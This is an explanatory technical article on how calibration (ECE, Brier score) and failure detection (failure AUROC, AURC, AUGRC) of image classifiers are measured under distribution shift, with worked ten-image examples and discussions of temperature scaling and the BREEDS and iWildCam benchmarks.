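# Calibration and failure detection under distribution shift in image classification

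## What do calibration and failure detection measure, and how do they differ?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class, such as an animal species, from a fixed list. Current classifiers are mostly neural networks, and they give each answer a number between 0 and 1 that users read as confidence. Calibration measures how closely that number matches the classifier's accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Failure detection measures how well confidence ranks the answers, with wrong ones below right ones. Both matter most under distribution shift, when the images in use differ from those the developers trained on, because classifiers then tend to make more mistakes and usually nobody has the correct labels to count them.

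Developers normally split their labelled images into three sets. The network learns its parameters from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make the remaining choices, such as when to stop training or the confidence below which the system should decline to answer. They use the test set only at the end, to produce the results that papers report. If the three sets are random splits of one pool, the test set is in-distribution. A shifted test set comes from a different source, but the validation set usually still comes from the original pool, so any constant tuned on it may not suit the shifted images.

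For each image the last layer of the network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the largest p is the prediction, and that largest p is the confidence. For example, logits of 3, 1.6 and 1.6 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.165 and 0.165, so the confidence is 0.67. The formula does not guarantee that these probabilities match real frequencies. With K classes, the confidence also cannot fall below 1/K. Researchers have proposed many other confidence scores, meaning any function of the image and the model that ranks predictions by trustworthiness. A score can be any real number if it is used only for ranking, but it must lie between 0 and 1 to be assessed for calibration.

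### Kinds of shift

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the main kinds of distribution shift with a classifier that separates apes from bears. In a subtype shift, the test images show kinds of ape that were absent from training, although "ape" was a training label. In a subgroup shift, the test images show the same kinds of animal as the training images but in different proportions, so a group that was rare in training may be common at test time. In a location shift, the images come from camera sites that were not in the training set. In a corruption shift, noise, blur, fog or heavy compression degrades otherwise familiar images. In a new-class shift, the image shows something outside the trained classes, such as a meerkat or a house number.

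The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Jaeger and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for unseen kinds within a known class, and they note that the WILDS collection of benchmarks uses it for changed frequencies. They also group unseen kinds and unseen sites as "sub-class shift". A correct answer exists in the first four cases, but under new-class shift every answer is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence would be zero. Calibration is therefore impossible, because the highest softmax probability over K classes is never below 1/K. Failure detection still makes sense if the test also contains familiar images for the score to separate from the unfamiliar ones.

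### Calibration and its error

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level t, it gets exactly the share t of the images right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write this as:

Pr(prediction is correct | confidence = t) = t

A finite test set rarely holds many images with exactly the same confidence, so nobody can check the condition directly. The usual workaround is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the images into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

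ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b, n is the total number of images, acc_b is the share of correct predictions in the bin, and conf_b is the bin's mean confidence. A common choice is 15 bins of equal width. An ECE of 0.10 means that accuracy and mean confidence within a bin differ by ten percentage points on average, with each bin weighted by its number of images. Because ECE uses the absolute difference, an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same ECE.

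*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls binning a major limitation of ECE, because the choice of bins can influence the result and makes the metric sensitive to small test sets. Binning can bias ECE downward or upward. Wide bins bias it downward when errors in opposite directions cancel. If half the images in a bin have confidence 0.9, the other half 0.7, and the classifier gets 80% right in both halves, one bin gives an ECE of zero, while two bins give 0.10. Having few images per bin biases ECE upward, because chance alone separates accuracy from confidence and the absolute value counts every such gap as error. For a perfectly calibrated model that gives every image a confidence of 0.8, the expected ECE is about 0.10 on a test set of ten images and about 0.01 on a thousand. A rare group of images can therefore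 look worse calibrated than a large group even when it isn't.

The Brier score is computed image by image, without bins. It takes the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), sums these over the classes, and averages the sums over images. A prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.14 if the first class is correct and 1.14 if the second is. Lower scores are better. The score is "proper", meaning that predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that it also uses the probabilities of all classes, whereas ECE uses only the largest. However, a more accurate model tends to have a lower Brier score whether or not its confidence is well calibrated. Jaeger and colleagues object that the score combines calibration with ranking, so a reader who needs only one of them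 cannot tell which has improved.

### Failure detection, with ten images

Failure detection depends only on how confidence scores rank predictions. *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) defines ranking quality as the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. This probability is called failure AUROC because it equals the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve, which here plots the share of correct predictions that pass a threshold against the share of wrong predictions that pass. Failure AUROC is 1 when the scores separate correct from wrong predictions perfectly and 0.5 when the scores are random.

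In practice, a ranking is used to let the system decline to answer when its confidence is low. A selective classifier answers only when the score reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the share of images that it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Galil and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its error rate is about 5% when it answers everything. If it declines the fifth of the images with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest falls to about 0.5%.

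Every metric can be calculated by hand on a smaller example. A classifier ranks ten test images from most to least confident and is wrong on those at ranks 3, 8 and 10. Each row of the table shows the results if the system answers only down to that rank. The last column gives the generalised risk, which counts the same errors as the selective risk but divides them by all ten images.

| Rank | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
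|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 30% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Seven right predictions and three wrong ones form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The errors at ranks 3, 8 and 10 have two, six and seven right predictions above them, respectively, so 15 pairs are in the correct order and the failure AUROC is 15/21 = 0.714. At 50% coverage the system gives five answers, one of them wrong, so the selective risk is 1/5 = 20% and the generalised risk is 1/10 = 10%.

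Measuring calibration requires the actual confidence values, not just their ranking. Suppose the top five images have an average confidence of 0.95 and the bottom five 0.65. The classifier gets four of the top five right, a gap of 0.15, and three of the bottom five, a gap of 0.05, so it is overconfident in both halves. With these halves as bins, ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. ECE would be the same if the error in the top half fell on a different image in that half. Failure AUROC could change, because it depends on how the images are ranked, but it would not change if the confidences were all lower and in the same order.

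### Two areas under a curve

Selective risk at one coverage describes one operating point. To compare methods across all thresholds, researchers have most often used AURC, the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage. On a finite test set, AURC is roughly the average of the selective-risk column, or 0.187 in the example, and lower is better. AURC values from different papers are not always comparable, because implementations differ in how they handle ties and the ends of the curve. Jaeger and colleagues had to repair two earlier implementations. Papers also often report AURC multiplied by 1,000.

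Jaeger and colleagues use AURC, which combines accuracy with ranking, rather than failure AUROC, which measures ranking alone, because many confidence methods change the classifier itself, for example by altering its training loss. Each method therefore creates its own set of errors to detect. A method that damages the classifier may add mistakes that are easy to spot, which raises its failure AUROC. They found a mild form of this problem with ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the softmax over many passes with random units switched off. But Monte Carlo dropout had the more accurate classifier and a better (lower) AURC, with 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100, in thousandths. AURC is the relevant measure for someone who wants few undetected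 errors.

AURC has a defect, however, because it gives errors more weight the higher they rank in confidence. In the example, the error at rank 3 raises the selective risk by 1/3 when three images pass, by 1/4 when four pass, and so on down to 1/10. It contributes 0.143 of the total AURC of 0.187. At rank 1 the same error would contribute 0.293, about twice as much. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. AURC is an error rate in which each error has the weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of images with equal or lower confidence. The average weight over all images is 1. An error in the middle of the ranking has weight 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3, and one at the 99th percentile 4.6, and the weight grows without limit as G approaches 1.

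Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace this to a confusion of two probabilities. Selective risk is the probability of an error given that the system has answered. That is the right figure for a patient whose scan has already passed the threshold. Someone who compares methods across all thresholds wants the probability that an incoming image is both misclassified and answered, which is the generalised risk. The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage is AUGRC. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, lower is better, and it has a closed form:

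AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

AUGRC is half the probability that two images drawn at random are either both errors or an error ranked above a correct prediction. In the example, accuracy is 0.7, so AUGRC = (1 − 0.714)(0.7)(0.3) + 0.5(0.3)² = 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105. (A plain average of the last column of the table gives 0.12 because it treats the curve as steps instead of joining its points with straight lines. The difference vanishes on large test sets.) AUGRC would be 0.045 if all three errors were ranked at the bottom, and the imperfect order adds the other 0.06. An error's weight in AUGRC is G, so the most confident error in a large test set counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

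Moving the errors around shows how far apart the two metrics can drift. All three orderings below have ten images and three errors.

| Ranks of the errors | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 10 | 0.714 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| 1, 8, 10 | 0.619 | 0.337 | 0.125 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0.571 | 0.197 | 0.135 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. The last row has the worst failure AUROC, but its AURC is far better than the middle row's because the most confident prediction in the middle row is an error. AUGRC ranks the rows in the same order as failure AUROC, as it always does when accuracy is equal.

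Traub and colleagues tested whether this matters outside toy cases. They ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC, and resampled each test set 500 times to check that the rankings were stable. The top three differed between the two metrics on five of the six datasets. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, as in the toy example, the classifier with the worse AURC was both more accurate and better at ranking correct predictions above errors. It used a learned abstention score, while the other used the entropy (spread) of predictions averaged over dropout passes. The first classifier made 446 errors, and a few of the most confident ones accounted for most of the harm to its AURC. Among these images, the researchers found some that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly have been measuring mistakes in the dataset.

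Some of these large reversals in rank reflect small differences in score. On the in-distribution images of BREEDS, one of the six datasets, the entropy score from dropout passes fell from fourth place to ninth, but its AUGRC (in thousandths) was 6.98, compared with 6.86 for the plain softmax in fourth place. The reversals are better read as a reason to put little trust in narrow wins on AURC than as evidence that earlier comparisons picked terrible methods. A heavy penalty on confident errors can be defended, since users will act on them, but it should depend on how much harm those errors do in the application. In AURC it comes from dividing by a small number of answered images. Jaeger and two of his co-authors on the earlier paper, which recommended AURC as the primary metric, also co-wrote the paper that replaces AURC with AUGRC.

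Neither area is enough to decide which model to deploy. Galil and colleagues compare a large EfficientNet-V2 with a smaller vision transformer on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The EfficientNet has better overall accuracy and AURC. But it cannot reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while the transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below half. A user with a firm limit on errors should use the risk-coverage curve to compare the models' coverage at that limit.

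### Calibrated but useless, and the reverse

Galil and colleagues also supply the cleanest demonstration that calibration and ranking are different properties. Two models predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it attaches 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. The definitions above give these values:

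| | Accuracy | ECE | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 5% of predictions that are wrong. Model B is badly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong, so rejecting every prediction below 0.5 would remove all its errors. Both areas still favour model A because they count all of the classifier's errors, including those that the confidence score can detect. This ranking is sensible if the system must usually answer, but misleading if it can abstain most of the time.

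A confidence score that perfectly separates correct from wrong predictions can also be perfectly calibrated only if it is 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every wrong one. This is because predictions with the same confidence are then either all correct or all wrong, and calibration requires confidence to match accuracy. As Jaeger and colleagues note, the largest softmax probability cannot reach 0, so a softmax classifier that makes any errors cannot achieve both.

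Calibration and failure detection are less independent when calibration has to hold within groups of images. For example, suppose model A's images fall into two equal halves, an easy one where it is always right and a hard one where it is right 90% of the time. A uniform confidence of 0.95 is correct on average but off by 0.05 in each half. Requiring calibration in each half forces confidences of 1.0 and 0.9, and failure AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.76 because all the errors are in the hard half, which now has lower confidence. Rabanser and Papernot build on a theorem that if a model is calibrated across a rich enough family of groups, no auxiliary model from a matching class can predict its errors better than its own confidence does. Low aggregate ECE does not guarantee this. This matters in practice for subtype and subgroup shift, because a model can look calibrated on a mixture of groups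 while being miscalibrated on each of them, and a change in the mixture then exposes the error.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that rejecting doubtful cases requires only a ranking of predictions, not calibrated scores. The developer can use the validation set to pick a threshold that, for instance, lets 80% of images through or keeps errors below 5%, whatever the scale of the score. Calibration is necessary when someone uses the score itself to weigh the cost of acting on a diagnosis or to estimate the classifier's accuracy on a new, unlabelled collection. This argument holds in-distribution but is weaker under shift, because the threshold is a fixed score. If the scores of wrong predictions rise above it, the system may answer far too many of the new images even if their ranking is intact. Jaeger and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier to keep the error rate among answered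 images below 15%. The limit held on in-distribution test images but began to fail on corrupted ones.

### What rescaling does to the order

Improving either calibration or ranking may leave the other unchanged. Much work on calibration uses post-hoc recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's confidences using held-out data. Its simplest form applies a function to each confidence. If that function is strictly increasing, the order of the images doesn't change, so the failure AUROC, AURC and AUGRC don't change either. In the ten-image example, the map c → 0.6 + ⅔(c − 0.65) lowers the average confidences of the two halves from 0.95 and 0.65 to 0.80 and 0.60. These match the accuracies, so the two-bin ECE falls from 0.10 to zero. The failure AUROC stays at 0.714, and the confident error stays at rank 3.

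A map with flat stretches does not preserve the full ranking. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, so in the example the top five images would all get 0.8 and the bottom five 0.6. ECE is again zero, but the order within each half is lost, and failure AUROC drops to 13/21, or 0.619, with ties counted as half. Binning has improved calibration but made failure detection worse. Rabanser and Papernot therefore advise against binning for selective classification, and they cite experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which it consistently lowered the failure AUROC.

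Temperature scaling, the most popular recalibration method, looks like an increasing map and often passes for one. It divides all logits by a single constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. The predicted class never changes, and within one image the classes keep their order. Between images the order of the confidences can change, because the confidence depends on all the logits:

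confidence at T = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j / T))

The sum runs over the classes other than the predicted one, and d_j is the distance from the top logit down to the logit of class j. With two classes there is only one distance, and a larger distance gives a higher confidence at every temperature, so the order of predictions by confidence is fixed. With three or more classes, the sum has several terms that do not all change with T at the same rate, so the order can change.

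Temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose image A has logits (3, 2.5, −10) and image B has logits (3, 1.6, 1.6). At T = 1, B has the higher confidence, 0.67 against 0.62. At T = 2, A does, 0.56 against 0.50. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.3. As T approaches zero, the order becomes that of the margin between the top two logits, which is 1.4 for B and 0.5 for A. As T grows very large, the order becomes that of the top logit minus the average of all the logits, which is higher for A because its third logit is so low. Temperature scaling therefore selects from a range of different confidence scores, and the calibration data determine which one is used.

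The literature often describes temperature scaling as monotone, although it can change the order of images by confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a long treatment of selective prediction, lists it in its takeaway as an example of "monotone score-level calibration". Rabanser and Papernot use a similar label in their experiments, although their appendix contains a three-class pair whose order changes. They add that such swaps are very rare because the curves of two images cross, if at all, only at isolated temperatures. But isolated crossings only make exact ties rare, while a swap persists at every temperature beyond the crossing. Images A and B, for example, are in one order at T = 1 and in the other at T = 1.4, 2 and 5. The number of swaps depends on how many pairs cross between T = 1 and the developer's final temperature, and this has to be measured.

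Published results differ on whether temperature scaling improves failure detection. Rabanser and Papernot tested three network architectures on CIFAR-100 and found that it improved ECE on all of them but left the distance to an ideal confidence ordering largely unchanged. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that it improved failure AUROC in most cases, often substantially. The difference may arise because ImageNet has ten times as many classes, which gives the lower logits more room to influence the ordering, or because the studies used different metrics, but neither study isolates the cause.

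Rounding may also account for some of the improvement that researchers credit to temperature scaling. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit precision rounds very high softmax values to exactly 1, so confident predictions that should be ranked differently become tied. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the rounding affected 82% of the images and lowered failure AUROC from 94.9 in 64-bit precision to 85.9. They recommend either using 64-bit precision or applying a temperature before the softmax, since a temperature above 1 moves the values away from 1 and so preserves their differences. Temperature scaling can thus recover an order that the logits already contained, and researchers who compute the unscaled softmax in 32 bits cannot distinguish this recovery from a real change in the ranking.

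## How do subpopulation and camera-trap benchmarks construct shift?

Benchmarks create distribution shift by holding certain images out of training. BREEDS, a set of tasks that reuses ImageNet photographs, holds out certain kinds of animal or object. iWildCam holds out all the images from certain wildlife cameras. In both cases, other factors can change along with the intended one, and any of them may cause a drop in accuracy or calibration.

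### Two meanings of "subpopulation shift"

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, use "subpopulation shift" for a test set whose subpopulations are entirely absent from training. Their example is a classifier that has to recognise Dalmatians as dogs after training only on poodles and terriers. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, give the same name to a change in proportions. They treat a dataset as a mixture of domains, where a domain is a source of data such as one hospital or one camera:

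P_train = Σ_d q_d^train · P_d  and  P_test = Σ_d q_d^test · P_d

Here P_d is the distribution of images and labels in domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the mixture. WILDS uses "subpopulation shift" for cases where every test domain also occurs in training and only the shares differ. If no test domain occurs in training, WILDS calls the problem domain generalisation. BREEDS also uses the term "subpopulation shift", but its test subtypes do not occur in training, so with subtypes as the domains it is a case of domain generalisation. No shift therefore fits both definitions. The terms subtype shift (unseen subtypes) and subgroup shift (changed proportions) avoid the confusion.

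The two shifts affect calibration differently. Suppose a classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.90 and is right on 92% of a common group and 72% of a rare one. If the rare group makes up a tenth of the images, overall accuracy is 90% and the classifier looks calibrated. If its share rises to half, overall accuracy falls to 82% while confidence stays at 0.90, even though nothing has changed within either group. A developer with group labels could have found this error in the original validation set. But no validation set from the original pool can show how the classifier will perform on a subtype that the pool doesn't contain.

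Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, divide these cases further. They describe an image x by its core features, which determine the class y, and by attributes a, such as the background, which do not. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

The middle factor measures how strongly an attribute moves the prediction towards a class, and the last measures how common the class is. A classifier learns both from the training data, so it makes mistakes if either changes. This gives four basic types of shift, and one dataset may combine several.

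| Shift | Difference between training and test | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one class in training but not at test time | Too much confidence in that class whenever the attribute appears |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer in training | Lower confidence on images with the rare attributes |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are much rarer in training | Higher confidence in the common classes |
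| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes never occur in training | The classifier has to rely on core features |

Yang and colleagues derive the first three effects from the formula, but it gives no prediction for attribute generalisation. An attribute that never occurs in training has probability zero whether or not we condition on the class, so the middle factor is 0/0. The training data therefore do not determine the right confidence on such images, and the network's output depends on how it extrapolates.

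A method's success on changed proportions is also a poor guide to its success on unseen subtypes. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. Existing methods raised worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but made no overall progress under attribute generalisation, where test subtypes are missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues classify Living-17, one of the BREEDS tasks, as purely attribute generalisation. Standard training reached 27.7% accuracy on its worst group, and the alternatives in their main comparison ranged from 24.3% to 33.1%, so a few methods helped a little.

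### How BREEDS divides ImageNet

Santurkar and colleagues wanted to know exactly what caused the shift in their benchmark. A newly collected test set may differ from the training set in its cameras, photographers or selection rules as well as in its subjects, so they took both their training and test images from the thousand-class version of ImageNet and treated its original classes as subtypes of broader ones.

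ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy, WordNet, which groups them by meaning rather than appearance. For example, "umbrella" and "roof" are both under "covering". WordNet's dog branch is 25 times as large as its cat branch, so nodes at the same depth can differ greatly in specificity. A node can also have several parents, which would put the same images under two labels.

The researchers edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract nodes, merged redundant ones, added nodes to deepen branches, and attached disconnected branches to new parents. They grouped things by appearance instead of function and put equally specific categories, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", at the same depth. They also dropped ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere. Every node in the resulting tree has a single parent.

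Once the designer picks a depth, the remaining steps are automatic. Each node at that depth with enough ImageNet classes beneath it becomes a superclass, which is the label the classifier has to predict. Every superclass gets the same number of randomly chosen subclasses. Half of these, also chosen at random, go to the source domain for training, and the other half go to the target domain for the shifted test. The benchmark keeps ImageNet's split between training and validation images, so the source domain also has a test set of new photographs of the subclasses used in training.

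Santurkar and colleagues created four tasks this way. The table shows the accuracies of a ResNet-50 after standard training on the source domain.

| Task | Depth | Superclasses | Subclasses in each (source + target) | Examples of superclasses | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 3 | 13 | 10 + 10 | mammal, furniture | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 30 | 4 + 4 | carnivore, fruit | 89.3% | 51.2% |
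| Living-17 | 5 | 17 | 2 + 2 | ape, bear | 92.4% | 58.2% |
| Nonliving-26 | 5 | 26 | 2 + 2 | fence, ball | 88.1% | 41.8% |

In Living-17, for example, the draw for the superclass "bear" put the sloth bear and the American black bear in the source domain, and the brown bear and the polar bear in the target domain. By Yang and colleagues' image counts, the classifier trains on about 1,300 photographs of each source bear, all labeled "bear". The in-distribution test has 50 new photographs of each source bear, and the shifted test has 50 each of brown and polar bears. "Bear" is the correct label for all of them, and bears make up one seventeenth of the images in both tests. The kind of bear changes, along with whatever usually surrounds it in photographs, which for polar bears is often ice. The competing classes also matter, because white wolves are in the target domain and Arctic foxes are in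 the source domain. The classifier must label a white wolf as a wolf even though the white animals in its training images may be foxes.

Some superclasses are less coherent. "Footwear" in Entity-30 includes the maillot, a swimsuit, in its source domain and the knee pad in its target domain. "Produce" in Entity-13 has "corn" in the source domain and "ear" (of corn) in the target domain, so that pair hardly shifts. A few of the errors on these tasks are probably due more to the grouping than to the classifier.

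To check that the target images are recognisable, Santurkar and colleagues hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each annotator saw 20 source images from each of two superclasses, without their names, and then sorted 12 new images into the two groups. Annotators were only slightly less accurate on new images from the target domain than on those from the source domain, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the confidence interval. On the same two-way choices, the best network, a DenseNet-121, was more accurate than the annotators on source images and less accurate on target images. This is good evidence that the labels make sense to people, but weaker evidence that people generalise better from the same examples, because annotators can use what they already know about animals such as polar bears, even without seeing the word "bear".

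In another check, the researchers retrained only the last layer of the ResNet-50 on labeled target images, which raised its target accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 86.0%. Networks trained on the target domain from the start did better still. The features learned from sloth bears and black bears were therefore mostly usable for other bears. Much of the accuracy loss came from the last layer, which also produces the logits and hence the confidence.

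The size of the accuracy drop depends on which subclasses are assigned to the source and target. When Santurkar and colleagues chose target subclasses that were far from the source subclasses in the hierarchy, target accuracy fell much further than with a random split, while source accuracy hardly changed. Choosing closely related subclasses gave a milder shift. The drop also varies widely between superclasses within a task. It can't be safely compared across the four tasks, because they differ in the number of classes, the number of training images per class and the similarity of the subclasses. The same method can be used on other datasets with a class hierarchy, and *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) also applies it to iNaturalist and CIFAR-100.

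### Camera traps as a test of generalisation

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when it senses heat or movement. Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps and need classifiers because sorting the images by hand is slow. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) saw that the cameras also suit experiments on generalisation. No photographer frames the animal or picks the moment, and the background at each site changes little, so researchers can vary the site while much else stays the same.

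The images are hard to classify even when they come from a site in the training data. In Beery and colleagues' dataset, each trigger produces a burst of up to five frames about a second apart, and neighbouring frames can be nearly identical. Wind and heat rising from the ground also trigger the camera, and an animal may leave before the burst ends, so many frames are empty. Some cameras light the scene with infrared and others with a white flash. The animal may be dim, blurred, tiny, camouflaged, behind a bush, or so close that only part of its body shows. A few species account for most of the images at each site, and the mix differs from site to site.

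The benchmark uses 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images in 15 animal classes plus "empty". Nine randomly chosen sites form the test set for new locations, and one more is used for validation. At the other ten sites, images from even-numbered days are used for training, and those from odd-numbered days form the test set for familiar locations. Alternating days removed most of the seasonal differences in vegetation and species that a split at a single date had introduced.

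An Inception-v3 network misclassified 19.1% of the non-empty images at familiar sites and 41.0% at new ones. On images cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping roughly halves the gap in percentage points, from 22.0 to 11.4, though Beery and colleagues stress that the relative increase is larger with cropping, 140% against 115%. Cropping removes most of the background, but it also means the network doesn't have to find the animal, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the background alone. Training on more images from the same ten sites made little difference to accuracy on crops from new sites, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

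The network made some of its mistakes at new sites with high confidence. In one burst, it mistook a bobcat for a cat in all three frames, with a mean confidence of 0.82. In another, it mistook a bobcat in an unusual pose for a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84.

Beery and colleagues thought different species frequencies were unlikely to explain the gap, because the pooled frequencies at the familiar and new sites were similar. But the mix of species still varies from site to site, so a network can learn to associate a particular clearing with coyotes. That shortcut helps on other days at the same site but is useless or misleading elsewhere, even if coyotes are equally common overall in both groups of sites. In the scheme of Yang and colleagues, this is a spurious correlation in which the site is the attribute.

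The yearly iWildCam competitions developed the idea. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019) used camera traps from the American Southwest and announced plans for more species and regions. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) moved the test to a new region with a partly different set of species. Adding new-class shift to location shift makes the task more realistic but harder to interpret. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute the sometimes catastrophic losses in new regions to both changed backgrounds and unseen species. *WildIng* (2026) combines the original dataset with images from the Serengeti to study shifts between continents.

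### iWildCam in WILDS

For the WILDS version of iWildCam, which adapts the 2020 competition data, Koh and colleagues separated the two problems again by removing test images of any class that doesn't occur in training. A correct answer is therefore always available. The dataset has 203,029 images from 323 cameras in several countries, sorted into 182 classes. The "empty" class covers about a third of the images.

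Koh and colleagues assigned whole cameras at random to training, validation or testing. They set aside some days from the training cameras for in-distribution validation and testing, and kept each burst within a single split. The results in the table are for their baseline, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, averaged over three runs.

| Split | Cameras | Images | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
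| Training | 243 | 129,809 | – | – |
| Validation, familiar cameras | from the training cameras | 7,314 | 82.5% | 48.8 |
| Test, familiar cameras | from the training cameras | 8,154 | 75.7% | 47.0 |
| Validation, new cameras | 32 | 14,961 | 62.7% | 37.4 |
| Test, new cameras | 48 | 42,791 | 71.6% | 31.0 |

Holding out whole cameras prevents frames from the same burst from landing in both training and test sets, as they would if individual images were split at random. It also prevents the network from scoring well by recognising the scene, which it could do even without such near-duplicates if both sets showed the same trees from the same angle. This split also matches practice, since ecologists typically train a classifier on existing cameras and then use it on new ones.

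Macro F1 is the main metric because accuracy barely reflects performance on rare species, which are often the ones that conservation depends on. For each class, precision is the share of predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of that class's images that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so a species with ten images counts as much as one with ten thousand. For example, a classifier that always predicted "empty" would be right on about 34% of the full dataset. Its F1 would be about 0.51 for "empty" and zero for the other 181 classes, giving a macro F1 of about 0.3 on the table's scale of 0 to 100.

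The apparent size of the shift depends on the metric. From familiar to new test cameras, accuracy falls by 4.1 points and macro F1 by 16.0. Accuracy also depends heavily on which new cameras are sampled. It differs by 8.9 points between the two sets of new cameras, validation and test, more than twice the 4.1-point drop. The set with the lower accuracy also has the higher macro F1. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller share of empty images at the validation cameras and partly to the classes present, because macro F1 averages only over classes that occur in the split and not every split contains all 182.

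ECE pools images just as accuracy does, so on iWildCam it mostly reflects calibration on empty frames, common species and busy cameras. The number of images per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. The labels are also noisy, because some ecologists label every frame of a burst with the animal that appears in one of them. If a classifier correctly predicts with high confidence that such a frame is empty, the prediction is counted as a confident error, which is the kind that raises AURC most.

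The accuracy gap may come from harder test images as well as from shift. Koh and colleagues argue that the ideal comparison uses the same test images for two models, one trained on the original domains and the other on the test domains. In their tumour-detection task, they came close to this by adding one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the gap was not due only to harder slides. They ran no such control for iWildCam. They reason that random assignment should make familiar and new cameras about equally difficult, but they note that cameras vary widely and recommend the stricter comparison for future work.

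The benchmark offers two validation sets, one from the training cameras and one from new cameras. Koh and colleagues tuned the baseline on the new cameras and reached a macro F1 of 31.0 on the new test cameras, compared with 29.8 when they tuned on the training cameras. The difference is small, but anyone who fits a temperature or an abstention threshold on iWildCam also has to choose between the two sets. Validation images from new cameras already provide information about location shift, which a developer with data only from existing cameras may not have.

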